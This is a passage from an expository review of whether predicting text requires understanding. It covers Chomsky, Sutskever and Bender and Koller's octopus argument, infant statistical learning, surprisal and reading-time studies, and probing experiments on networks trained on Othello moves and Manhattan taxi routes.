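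Pereira's result refutes the claim that every statistical model must treat the two sentences alike. Both contain the same five words, so they differ only in word order. The result does not show that probability and grammaticality are the same. A long grammatical sentence full of rare names is usually less probable than a short ungrammatical one made of common words. Chomsky likewise argued that if word sequences were ranked by probability, grammatical and ungrammatical ones would be scattered throughout the list.

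Manning, in *Probabilistic syntax*, describes another of Chomsky's objections, that statistical models mix facts about the world with facts about language. "New York" is more common in text than "Dayton, Ohio", but not for any linguistic reason. This is a difficulty for someone who wants a theory of grammar alone. But a predictor used to measure the entropy of English needs both kinds of knowledge, and a good score reflects both.

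Chomsky also argued that no machine with a finite number of states can produce all the grammatical sentences of English and no others. In English, a sentence can go inside a pair such as "if" and "then" or "either" and "or", and that sentence can contain another such pair. A machine has to keep track of which pairs are unfinished, and in what order. With two kinds of pair and up to ten levels of nesting, there are 2,047 possible lists of unfinished pairs. With no limit on nesting, there are infinitely many.

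A source that produces such sentences with no limit on nesting has infinitely many causal states, because each list of unfinished pairs allows different continuations. A finite predictor can still come extremely close to the source's entropy rate, since people almost never nest sentences ten deep. Chomsky considered limiting the levels of nesting but thought the resulting grammar would be too complicated to be of interest. His argument about finite machines therefore holds for a perfect grammar of an idealised English, but it hardly limits how well a finite machine can predict real text.

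In *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*, Norvig agrees that a model of which words follow which cannot capture all of language, but he objects that Chomsky rejected probabilistic models in general because of the shortcomings of one old kind. Chomsky was slightly more cautious than that. He allowed in a footnote that a subtler relation between statistics and syntax might exist, although he knew of no proposal without obvious flaws. *Generative Linguistics, Large Language Models, and the Social Nature of Scientific Success* (2025) argues that Chomsky's real target was a very narrow theory of learning, in which people merely record which words they have heard together. Pereira's class model is also evidence against that theory, because it succeeds by using categories that no one can observe directly in the text.

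### Does predicting text require a model of what produced it?

In a March 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, made the much stronger claim that predicting the next token well means understanding "the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". People write as they do because they have thoughts, feelings and ideas. Those causes leave statistical patterns in text, and Sutskever argued that a network has to understand the causes to compress the patterns.

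The theory of causal states supports part of this argument. If a character's secret plan changes what is likely to happen in the next chapter, and the earlier text contains clues to the plan, a perfect predictor must make different predictions than it would without those clues. A predictor that has learned only spelling and grammar cannot reach the entropy rate if the text also depends on plans, facts and reasoning.

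But a perfect predictor needs only the differences that affect the text, and it may represent them in a form quite unlike the original causes. The even process could come from a coin flip before each pair of 1s, or from a device that randomly sets the number of pairs at the start of each run, using suitable probabilities. The two mechanisms produce sequences with identical statistics, so prediction cannot reveal which one is at work. Similarly, a predictor of the three-state source never learns whether the hidden state is A or B, only how likely each is.

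Sutskever went further, suggesting that a network trained on ordinary people's writing could work out how a person of far greater ability would behave. No such person appears in the training data, so a low prediction error there doesn't guarantee that the network would predict them correctly. It still might, if it has learned general causes and can extend them to new cases. That depends on how well the network generalises, and in a later interview, *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), he told Patel that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

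### The octopus and the meaning of words

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only to predict text cannot learn meaning. They distinguish form, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file, from meaning, which they define as the relation between an expression and what its speaker intends to communicate. They argue that because intentions concern things outside language, a learner that sees only form has no data connecting words with those things.

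Bender and Koller illustrate the argument with two English speakers stranded on separate islands, who exchange messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but learns to predict each person's replies from statistical patterns. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering one of them in the other's place.

The octopus can manage small talk, which requires little beyond coherent text. When the islander describes a new coconut catapult, it can reply "Cool idea, great job!" because similar messages have received that reply before. Then a bear chases the islander, who asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. Bender and Koller say the octopus will fail here because it cannot connect the words with real objects. When they gave the language model GPT-2 a similar request, it produced the text "You're not going to get away with this!"

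Their argument combines a claim about what meaning is with a prediction about behaviour. On their definition, the octopus clearly lacks something, since it could not pick out a coconut placed in front of it. But it doesn't follow that the octopus would fail to give useful advice in words, which depends on how much the messages reveal about coconuts, sticks and bears. If people have often written that long sticks keep animals at a distance and sharp ones cause injury, the octopus may be able to combine those statements into a sensible answer.

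Pereira had suggested something similar twenty years earlier. He agreed that people learn language in a rich physical setting and that a theory of language as a self-contained system leaves this out. But he proposed a weaker kind of grounding, in which sentences provide evidence about other sentences. A learner could show this kind of understanding by judging whether one statement follows from another or whether an answer fits a question. A learner who has never seen a raft can still conclude that the islander cannot leave on one that has sunk.

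Bender and Koller reply that more text would not help, because people constantly have new things to say, so the octopus would need to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and answers. This does not follow, because a learner can find a rule instead. The even process produces infinitely many different strings, but one bit of memory is enough to predict all of them. The argument from infinite variety does not settle whether text contains enough regularity for a learner to find equally general rules about the world.

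Bender and Koller argue that a model trained only on the code of computer programs has no information about what the programs do when they run. They accept, however, that text sometimes contains more than form. Colleagues pointed out that public code often includes tests that state the correct output for a given input. Bender and Koller agree that a learner could use these tests to discover some of the code's meaning, but only if its developers had equipped it to recognise and interpret them. Ordinary web text contains many similar pairings, such as recipes with descriptions of the result, or questions with answers. Experiments could test whether a learner needs special equipment to use them.

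Their discussion of translation shows why the dispute is hard to settle. They write that if models trained separately on text in two languages could translate as well as models trained on matched translations, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. They then offer another interpretation, that accurate translation does not require understanding. If every successful performance can be explained this way, no behaviour could count as evidence of meaning, and their claim becomes one about definitions.

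### Which premises experiments can test

Experiments can test the claims about behaviour. Bender and Koller predict that a system trained only on text will eventually respond differently from someone who knows what the words refer to. Researchers can check this by giving such a system new situations that no text describes. Most chatbots are poor subjects because their developers also train them on people's ratings of their answers, and often on images. A good answer from such a chatbot to the islander's request would therefore not refute the argument about learning from form alone.

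Sutskever's claim is easiest to test with an artificial source, because researchers know its hidden states and can calculate the correct beliefs about them. They can train a network only to predict the symbols, then look for those beliefs in its internal activity and check whether changing that activity changes the predictions. Nobody knows the full list of causal states for English, but researchers can test individual distinctions by changing one fact early in a text and checking whether the predictions change appropriately many pages later.

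Chomsky's challenge leads to tests that compare sentences with the same words in different orders, or sentences with more levels of nesting than the training data contained. Success on the deeper sentences would suggest that the model had learned a general rule rather than a list of common patterns, but not that children learn the rule in the same way. Piantadosi claims in *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language* that the success of language models undermines nearly every strong argument that knowledge of language is innate. Their success does weaken arguments that no general learner could acquire grammar from text, but it is less relevant to how children acquire grammar from a much smaller amount of speech.

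To compare language models with human learners, researchers have trained models on "impossible" languages, artificial ones with rules that no human language is known to use. If people are born disposed towards certain grammars, a good model of human learning should find these languages harder to learn. *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) argues that models fail this test because they learn several such languages almost as easily as English. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) adds that linguists still have no solid theory of which languages are impossible. Without one, it is hard to tell whether a model that learns an artificial language easily is unlike a human learner, or whether people could have learned that language too.

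## Prediction in human learning and reading

People who know a language can predict it, but this does not show how they learned it. A child might learn by predicting the next sound or word and adjusting after every mistake, as language models do in training. Another might learn by storing common phrases and connecting words with objects, and become able to predict only as a result. Either would grow up to do well at Shannon's guessing game. Psychologists have looked for better evidence in what people remember, what infants pick up from unfamiliar sounds, and how long readers spend on each word.

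### Memory for strings that resemble English

Miller and Selfridge (1950), in *Verbal Context and the Recall of Meaningful Material*, studied how recall changes as strings of words follow the statistics of English more closely. They adapted Shannon's method of generating such strings, taking each next word from a person instead of a book. They gave someone a common word such as "he", asked for a sentence containing it, and noted the word that followed it. They then gave that word to a second person, who had not heard the sentence, and so on until the list was long enough. For longer contexts, each person saw up to six of the preceding words. One list that used four preceding words ends "tell me the reason why you are is evident". Other lists contained words drawn at random from the 30,000 most common in English, scrambled words from the generated lists, or real prose.

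Twenty people, mostly students at Harvard and Radcliffe, heard recordings of lists of 10 to 50 words and wrote down what they remembered. They recalled a larger share of the words as the lists came closer to English, but the improvement stopped before the lists made sense. Two words of context were enough to make a 20-word list as memorable as real prose, while a 50-word list needed four. Miller and Selfridge concluded that meaningful text is easy to learn because it preserves familiar short-range associations, not because of its meaning.

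The experiment doesn't fully separate the two. Any five consecutive words in the list quoted above come from a sentence that someone made up, so they usually mean something. The volunteers also heard the lists of each length in a fixed order, from the most random to real prose, so practice may have raised the later scores.

The English-like lists were probably easier because their words carried less information. A word drawn at random from 30,000 carries 14.9 bits, while a word of prose carries about 5.5 bits if English has one bit per symbol. Someone who knows English therefore has less to remember and can fill gaps by guessing. These volunteers had learned the statistics of English years earlier, so an experiment on how people learn such statistics needs a language that is new to them.

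### Two minutes of syllables

Fluent speech has no reliable pauses between words, so infants must find the boundaries some other way. One clue is the transitional probability from one syllable to the next:

transitional probability of Y after X = frequency of XY ÷ frequency of X

The probability that one syllable will follow another is usually higher inside a word than across a word boundary. In "pretty baby", for example, "ty" is more likely to follow "pre" than "ba" is to follow "ty".

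Saffran, Aslin and Newport (1996), in *Statistical learning by 8-month-old infants*, tested whether infants can use this clue alone. For two minutes, 24 infants heard a synthetic voice run four invented words together without pauses or stress, as in "bidakupadotigolabubidaku". Inside a word, each syllable was always followed by the same one. At the end of a word, any of the other three words could follow, so the transitional probability dropped to 1/3. The surprisal of the next syllable was 0 bits inside a word and 1.58 bits at the start of a new one. English has a similar pattern, since Shannon's subject made most errors at the beginnings of words.

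In the test that followed, a light blinked to one side of the infant while a loudspeaker repeated a three-syllable string. The string repeated until the infant looked away for two seconds or 15 seconds had passed, and the experimenters recorded how long the infant kept looking. On average, infants listened to the invented words for 7.97 seconds and to new orderings of the same syllables for 8.85 seconds. The longer listening time for the new orderings suggests that the infants recognised the invented words.

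A second group of 24 infants had a harder test. This time, the strings that were not words joined the last syllable of one word to the first two of another, so the infants had heard them in the stream. The infants listened to the words for 6.77 seconds and to these part-words for 7.60 seconds. The differences in both tests were less than a second but statistically significant.

Infants could have passed the second test without tracking how well one syllable predicts another. In a stream of 180 words, each of the four words occurs about 45 times and each part-word about 15 times, so the infants may have noticed which strings were common. Experimenters can separate the two explanations by making some words more frequent, so that a part-word that spans two common words occurs as often as a rare word. A follow-up study, *Computation of Conditional Probability Statistics by 8-Month-Old Infants*,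 identified transitional probability as the statistic that infants used. Aslin and Saffran (2025), in *Statistical learning*, say that learners can also use the frequency of syllable pairs.

Neither version of the experiment shows that infants predict while they listen, because the test came after the stream and measured recognition. An infant could pass it by anticipating each syllable or by only storing which syllables occurred together.

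### How far infants' statistics reach

In the same issue of *Science*, Bates and Elman wrote that the experimenters "have proven that babies can learn". Most theories of the time stressed innate knowledge of language, so the result mattered beyond finding words. Saffran and colleagues were more careful, suggesting that similar learning might support other parts of language, but also that infants might be born with a bias towards certain statistics.

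Thirty years later, Aslin and Saffran accept that such biases are necessary. A stream of speech has infinitely many statistics, and an infant has no time to check them all. In their account, earlier learning narrows the search. Once infants have found some words, they can start to track sequences of words, which they could not do when they heard only syllables.

Experiments since the late 1990s have shown that infants also generalise beyond the examples they have heard. An infant who has heard "ga ti ga" and similar strings may treat "wo fe wo" as familiar. Transitional probabilities between particular syllables cannot explain this, because the infant has never heard "wo" followed by "fe". The infant must have learned something more abstract, such as the repetition of the first syllable. Pereira's model of word classes similarly gave a reasonable probability to word pairs absent from its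 training data. According to Aslin and Saffran, infants generalise more broadly when they hear many different examples of a pattern than when they hear few.

The original experiment therefore shows that infants can learn simple statistics quickly and without rewards or corrections. It provides much less evidence about grammar. Aslin and Saffran themselves want researchers to move on from isolated problems, such as syllable triplets, to the complicated speech infants hear.

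### Reading time as a measure of surprisal

Researchers can look for prediction in adults as they read. According to surprisal theory, the extra time a reader needs for a word is proportional to its surprisal. Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026), in *surprisal is Not a Theory*, trace the theory to two papers. Hale (2001) linked reading times to the probabilities that a program for analysing grammar gave to unfinished sentences, and Levy (2008) developed this into a general account of reading effort.

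The theory treats reading as a revision of beliefs. Suppose a reader considers three ways a sentence might continue, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and the next word rules out the first. The other two now have a probability of 1/2 each. The relative entropy between the new beliefs and the old ones is

½ log₂(½ ÷ ¼) + ½ log₂(½ ÷ ¼) = 1 bit.

The continuations that contained this word had a total probability of 1/2, so its surprisal is also 1 bit. Surprisal always equals the size of the revision in the reader's beliefs, because a word of probability p multiplies the probability of every surviving continuation by 1/p. If the effort of reading comes from revising beliefs, it should increase with surprisal.

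A reader could do all of this revision after seeing the word, so a link between surprisal and reading time is compatible with prediction but doesn't require it.

Wilcox, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Testing the Predictions of Surprisal Theory in 11 Languages*, ran the broadest test. They used eye-movement recordings from 29 to 54 native speakers of each language, who had read 12 encyclopedia-style articles with the same content across languages. The languages included Korean, Turkish, Finnish and Hebrew. The team used language models to calculate each word's surprisal, and measured how long readers looked at the word before their eyes first moved to another. They then checked whether adding surprisal to word length and frequency improved predictions of reading times.

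With a multilingual model, surprisal predicted reading times in all eleven languages. Each extra bit of surprisal added between 2 and 4 milliseconds to the first look at a word. Smith and Levy (2013) had earlier found 3.75 milliseconds per bit for English newspaper text, using probabilities from counts of short word strings. These effects are small. A word with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has 9 more bits of surprisal than a word with a probability of 1 in 2. Those 9 bits add 18 to 36 milliseconds to a first look that usually lasts up to a quarter of a second.

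Wilcox and colleagues also tested whether the relationship is linear. If it is, the total time that surprisal adds to reading a sentence depends only on the total surprisal, not on how it is distributed among the words. Curves fitted the data no better than straight lines in any of the languages. Shain and colleagues also found a linear relationship, but other teams have reported that the effect of each additional bit grows or shrinks as surprisal rises.

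Better evidence that readers predict ahead comes from the uncertainty before a word appears. Wilcox and colleagues measured this as the entropy of each model's predictions, which is the expected surprisal of the next word. Adding entropy as a predictor alongside the actual word's surprisal improved the fit to reading times in eight of the eleven languages, significantly in three of them and in the pooled data. Readers seem to adjust their pace partly to how hard they expect the next word to be. The effect is weak, and replacing surprisal with entropy made the predictions of reading times worse.

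### Why better predictors fit readers worse

If readers were ideal predictors, the language models with the lowest scores in bits per character should match their reading times best. Studies up to about 2020 found that better models matched reading times more closely, but later studies found the opposite.

Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, compared how well surprisal from 17 models fit two sets of human reading times. The models came from three families and had between 124 million and 66 billion parameters. One set of reading times came from 181 people who read ten stories, pressing a key to reveal each word, and the other from the eye movements of ten people who read 67 newspaper editorials. In each family and on both sets, surprisal from the smallest model fit best, and each larger model did worse.

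Surprisal from the larger models underestimated reading times most on names and on other nouns and adjectives. Oh and Linzen (2025), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, give the example of a sentence about the city where Elvis Presley was born. A large model gives "Tupelo" a high probability, but many readers don't know his birthplace and slow down. Models also keep an exact record of the text so far. When a passage repeats, they give the repeated words probabilities near one, while people speed up much less than they would if they remembered every word.

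How well a model's surprisal predicts reading times depends on the amount of training as well as the size of the model. Oh (2023), in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, found that most models fit reading times best after about two billion tokens of training and then diverge from human expectations. *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal in Reading* (2026) reports that the misfit of large models persists even when their training text excludes the test passages, so memorisation of those passages alone does not explain it.

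Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, propose that the eyes respond mainly to simple local statistics. They compared word counts from six large text collections with the reading times of 470 people on 55 short passages. A word's frequency, either overall or after the preceding word, correlated more strongly with reading time than counts based on longer contexts did. They also followed a set of language models through training and found that the models matched readers best at about the stage when their predictions most resembled the word counts. Common words also tend to be short, which may account for part of the correlation with frequency.

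The timing of eye movements makes this proposal plausible. Readers usually leave a word within 250 milliseconds, and the brain needs at least 110 milliseconds to prepare the movement. Yet the N400, the brain response that researchers associate with retrieving a word's meaning, occurs 300 to 500 milliseconds after the word appears. The brain must often start the next movement before it has fully combined the latest words with the rest of the sentence.

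*Using LMs to Model the Effects of Context and Coreference* (2026) complicates both findings. On OneStop, a reading dataset released in 2025 with more participants than any earlier one, the second-smallest GPT-2 model consistently fit the data better than the smallest. Among short contexts, shorter ones gave a better fit, as Michaelov and Levy would expect, but contexts that covered many earlier sentences gave the best fit. Readers apparently use distant text, and the point at which a model predicts too well to match human reading may depend on the dataset.

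Large models can therefore give the best estimates of the entropy of English and still be poor measures of how predictable a text is to a person.

### Sentences that mislead the reader

Ordinary prose contains few sentences that are hard to parse, so a theory can fit it well without explaining difficult grammar. Garden-path sentences, which lead readers towards one structure before a later word reveals another, directly test whether a theory can explain such grammar. In "The girl fed the lamb remained calm", the girl seems to be feeding the lamb until "remained" shows that someone fed the lamb to her. Adding "who was" after "girl" removes the ambiguity.

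Huang, Arehalli and colleagues (2024) had 2,000 people read such sentences one word at a time, in *Large-scale benchmark yields no evidence that language model surprisal explains syntactic disambiguation*. The table shows how much longer they spent on the word after "remained" when the part in brackets was missing.

| Type of sentence | Extra reading time (milliseconds) |
|---|---|
| The girl (who was) fed the lamb remained calm | 202 |
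| When the girl attacked(,) the lamb remained calm | 150 |
| The girl found (that) the lamb remained calm | 64 |

The team used plain sentences in the same experiment to measure how many milliseconds each bit of surprisal adds, then applied that rate to the misleading ones. *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (Timkey, Dillon and Linzen, 2026) gives a simplified version of the calculation for the first type. The ambiguity adds about 4 bits of GPT-2 surprisal over three words. At 2 milliseconds per bit, readers should slow down by 8 milliseconds, but they slowed down by more than 300. Many of them never recovered the correct meaning. Huang and colleagues found that only 44 per cent of answers to questions such as "Did the girl feed the lamb?" were right.

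Timkey, Dillon and Linzen tested whether the models have an advantage because they can keep several interpretations open while people commit to one. They used networks that build explicit grammatical structures as they predict, and varied the limit on the number of structures from 1,000 down to one. Tighter limits generally raised the predicted slowdown, except at a single structure, where the networks parsed even the clear sentences badly. No limit brought the prediction close to the human figure, and neither did removing every correct interpretation.

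Surprisal comes close to predicting how much an ambiguity slows readers who keep moving forward, but it greatly underestimates how often they look back and how long that delays them. In *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty*, Timkey, Huang and colleagues (2026) recorded the eye movements of 368 readers and compared them with 409 sets of surprisal estimates from language models. When readers moved straight on from the word that resolved the ambiguity, the ambiguity added 17 milliseconds to their time on that word, and GPT-2 predicted 12. The ambiguity also made readers 92 per cent more likely to look back, while the largest increase that any of the main models predicted was 8 per cent. When readers did look back, they took an extra 313 milliseconds to get past the word, while the highest prediction was 29.

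A different curve relating surprisal to time could not fix this, because readers took very different times on words with similar surprisal. Among words with 12 to 15 bits of surprisal, readers who looked back took about 800 milliseconds to move on in ordinary sentences and 1,840 in misleading ones. Surprisal seems to describe routine reading well, but readers who discover a mistake do further work that it does not measure.

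### Brain signals before a word

Researchers can also look for prediction in brain recordings, without relying on eye movements. The brain responds less strongly to predictable words, but this response comes after the word, so it may only show that such words are easier to process. Goldstein and colleagues (2022) instead examined brain activity before each word as people listened to speech. They found signals related to the upcoming word and argued that the brain, like a language model, continually predicts the next word.

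The objection is that neighbouring words are related whether or not anyone predicts. When a listener has just heard "New", the brain is still responding to that word, and "York" often comes next. A researcher could therefore use the response to "New" to guess "York" more often than chance, even if the listener expected nothing. One check is to repeat the analysis on a description of the earlier words alone. If that description gives as much information about the next word as the brain signal does, the signal is not evidence of prediction.

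Matches between brains and language models raise a similar difficulty. Huang and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which the models' internal activity predicted nearly all of the non-noise variation in brain responses to sentences. The models' activity also reflects grammar, meaning and topic, any of which could produce the match.

Language models can agree closely and still work differently, like the two perfect predictors of the even process. Buxó-Lugo and colleagues compared three language models with people's completions of about 3,000 sentences. The final probabilities from two of the models, GPT-2 and Pythia, had a correlation of 0.92. In Pythia, the probabilities of likely words rose gradually from layer to layer, while in GPT-2 they changed sharply at the last layer. A program's agreement with a person is therefore weak evidence of how the person makes predictions.

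All these studies of reading and listening also test adults who already know the language, so even proof that adults predict every word would not show that children learn by predicting. A direct test would give learners the same number of encounters with a new word but vary how strongly they expected something else. If prediction errors drive learning, learners with larger errors should remember more. If people mainly store what they hear, the number of encounters should matter most.

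### How much language a child hears

Oh and Linzen estimate that an English-speaking child has encountered at most 100 million words by the age of 12. The language model Llama 3 trained on about 15 trillion tokens, more than 100,000 times as much. Models best match reading times after training on two billion tokens, or roughly 1.5 billion words, which is well over twice Teahan and Cleary's highest estimate of what a 30-year-old has heard.

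This gap does not rule out learning by prediction. Children may predict and learn from errors as models do, but start with more useful biases or learn more from each example. They also see and touch what people are talking about, and they hear speech addressed to them. Parents rarely correct children's grammar, so children must learn much of it from exposure. However, Aslin and Saffran note that parents' responses shape the sounds infants make.

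In the BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition, teams train language models on 100 million words or fewer, rather than trillions. About 40 per cent of the text is speech to children or writing for them. Oh and Linzen report that these models learn robust rules of language, so learning by prediction can work with roughly the number of words a child meets. It is still unknown whether such training also removes the excess knowledge and memory that make larger models poor predictors of human reading.

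## Experiments on networks trained only to predict

To test what predictors learn, researchers have trained networks to predict sequences from several artificial sources, including small languages, a board game and a street map. The researchers know the rules behind the sequences but do not give them to the network. After training, they look inside the network for the structure that produced the sequences, and test the network in situations its training did not cover.

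### Reading a network's state and altering it

As a network processes a sequence, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict something from these numbers, such as what occupies one square of a game board. The researchers know the right answer for every sequence, so they can fit the probe on some sequences and test it on others.

An accurate probe does not by itself show that a network has learned the quantity being probed. Even an untrained network's activations carry information about the input, and a powerful probe may compute the quantity from that information. Researchers therefore run the same probe on an untrained network for comparison. A probe may also detect something that only correlates with the quantity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of a word's frequency, which correlates with its part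 of speech.

A probe may find information that the network does not use. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, calls this a main limitation of the method. To test causally whether the network uses the information, researchers change the activations to represent a different value, let the network finish its calculation, and check whether its predictions change to match the new value.

### Elman's small networks

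In *Finding Structure in Time*, Elman (1990) trained recurrent networks with as few as two hidden units, the units between input and output. After each symbol, the network copied the hidden units' values and used them as extra input with the next symbol, which gave it a memory.

One experiment used the sequence from the theory section in which two coin flips precede a symbol that shows whether they differ. After 600 passes through 3,000 symbols, the network's error was low at every third symbol, the only predictable one, and high at the other two. Its individual outputs showed that it applied the same rule everywhere, predicting each symbol from the two before it. Because that rule is reliable only at every third position, the error pattern does not by itself show that the network had learned the three-symbol cycle.

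Elman next used a stream of 4,963 letters, made from 200 simple sentences with a 15-word vocabulary and no spaces. The network's error was high at the start of each word and fell as the word went on, as the errors of Shannon's subject did. Elman suggested that a learner could use these peaks in error to find word boundaries, though common pairs of words might look like single words. He did not offer the network as a model of how children learn words, because children also use the situation in which they hear speech, and predicting speech is not their main goal.

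In the best-known experiment, Elman generated 10,000 sentences of two or three words, such as "woman smash plate", from 29 nouns and verbs. Each word had an arbitrary code that gave no clue to its meaning or grammar. After six passes through the 27,354 words, the network's outputs came close to the true frequencies of the possible next words. Elman averaged the hidden activity for each word over all its occurrences and grouped the words by the similarity of these averages. The words separated into nouns and verbs. The verbs divided by whether they took an object, and the nouns into animate and inanimate, with smaller groups for humans, large animals, food and breakable things.

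Elman reported a warning from his colleague Tony Plate that averaging could produce such groups artificially. Hidden activity depends strongly on the preceding words, and words of the same class tend to follow the same kinds of words. Elman also did not test whether altering this activity would change the predictions.

Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1988), in *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, trained a simple recurrent network on strings from a finite-state grammar. The network could learn to recognise the grammar's strings perfectly, and its hidden activity carried information useful for prediction about the whole path through the grammar.

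### A game board recovered from lists of moves

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A list of moves names only the squares, so you have to follow every flip since the start to work out the colours on the board.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on 20 million such lists from games of random legal moves. The network, Othello-GPT, was given no information about the board or the rules, yet its top prediction was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. To test whether it had memorised games, they trained another copy without the games that began with a particular one of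 the four possible first moves, about a quarter of all possible games. This copy's error rate was still only 0.02 per cent.

The team then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations, while a nonlinear probe has an extra layer. The table gives the lowest error across the network's layers.

| Probe | Untrained network | Trained on championship games | Trained on random games |
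|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 23.6% | 20.4% |
| Nonlinear | 25.4% | 9.4% | 1.7% |

The linear probe seems to have failed because it was trained on the wrong labels. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) used the same network but labelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. With these labels, a linear probe was 99.6 per cent accurate, compared with 75 per cent for black and white. The player about to move is black on one turn and white on the next, and a linear probe computes only a weighted sum, which cannot switch between the two colours each turn.

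For the causal test, Li and colleagues changed one square in the network's internal board and compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Each wrongly included or omitted move counted as one error. Over 1,000 positions, editing reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. On another 1,000 boards that legal play cannot reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Those boards could not have occurred in training, so the network must have been computing legal moves from the contents of the squares. Nanda and colleagues got similar results by simply adding the probe's direction for "mine" or "yours" to the activations.

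From about the middle of an Othello game, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves in an earlier layer of the network than the correct board. The usual account, as summarised in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), is therefore incomplete, because it says the network updates the board first and then uses it to find legal moves. Late in a game, few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves, so a simpler rule may be enough. Editing the network's representation of the board still changed its predictions in late positions, which suggests that it combines several methods.

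*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) checked the result by measuring how much of the board one can predict from the moves without working out any flips, and comparing the probes with that baseline. The claim that the network tracks the board held up best with the "mine" and "yours" labels. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game and found that they represented the board in similar ways.

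### Belief states in a transformer

A list of Othello moves determines the board exactly, but for many other sources an observer can have at best a belief state. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) looked for these belief states inside a transformer.

Their first source has three hidden states and produces the letters A, B and C. An observer's belief about the current state consists of three probabilities that add up to one, so it can be drawn as a point in a triangle. Plotting the correct belief after every possible sequence gives a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. The team fitted a linear map from the network's 64 activations to the three probabilities, and the mapped points formed the same fractal.

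A map with so many inputs might produce almost any picture, so the team shuffled the beliefs among the sequences and fitted the map again. The target still formed the same fractal, but the fitted points collapsed to the centre of the triangle. A map fitted on a fifth of the data also worked on the rest. The fractal became clearer as training went on and the network's predictions improved.

The researchers also used Elman's source of two coin flips and a third symbol. An observer who starts without knowing where the groups of three begin can have 36 beliefs, many of which give the same odds for the next symbol. The distances between the network's internal representations closely matched the distances between the beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) and matched the differences in next-symbol odds much less well (R² = 0.31), so the network represented more than those odds. The researchers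 could read the beliefs only from all the layers together.

Shai and colleagues did not alter the activations, so they showed that the beliefs are present but not how the network updates or uses them. They also cite a transformer built by hand that predicts the coin-flip source perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. Good prediction therefore doesn't require a linear representation, although training produced one. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) notes that belief-state geometry also appears in recurrent networks.

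### Taxi routes and an impossible map

Predicting legal moves can be a poor test of whether a network has learned the rules. Suppose players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000. A program that picks a column at random, without tracking the game, makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to argue for tests that examine longer continuations.

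Researchers trained transformers on routes through Manhattan, which they represented as a network of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each sequence gave a start, a destination and a list of compass directions. One training set contained shortest routes between the start and end points of real taxi rides, another had shortest routes with some variation, and a third had random walks.

The compression test uses two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination. The same continuations are legal after both, so the network should accept the same ones. Causal states rest on the same idea, but they are defined by how probable each future is, not only by which futures are possible. The distinction test uses routes that reach different intersections or have different destinations, and checks whether the network recognises continuations that are legal after only one of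 them. The last two columns show the share of complete routes that were valid when the researchers replaced 10 or 75 per cent of the network's turns with random legal ones. In every column, 1 is a perfect score.

| Training routes | Legal next turn | Position probe | Compression | Distinction (recall) | 10% detours | 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
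| Shortest, with variation | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.74 |

The first network produced the shortest possible route 97 per cent of the time when there were no detours, but it could hardly complete a valid route when one turn in ten was replaced.

The team also tried to draw the map implied by the random-walk network's routes. Their algorithm used real streets wherever it could, but it had to add some streets labeled northwest that ran east, and others that could exist only as flyovers. When the team added random errors to correct routes at the network's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to Manhattan's. They concluded that occasional slips in following a correct map did not explain the network's routes.

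### A second look inside the taxi network

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the random-walk network's activations and disagreed. At 99.6 per cent of intersections, they could identify the taxi's position from the activations at least 90 per cent of the time. They could also predict the next intersection from the activations and a move in 89 per cent of cases, using a probe tested on intersections it had not been fitted on.

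In their causal test, the researchers started with the taxi one move from its destination. They then changed its encoded position to another intersection, also one move from the destination but in a different direction. In 93 per cent of 200 trials, the network chose the correct move from the new position. It never did so without the edit, and did so in 8 per cent of trials when the team used random intersections. They also found that the activations encode the direction of the destination. Removing this signal left the moves legal but made distant destinations hard to reach.

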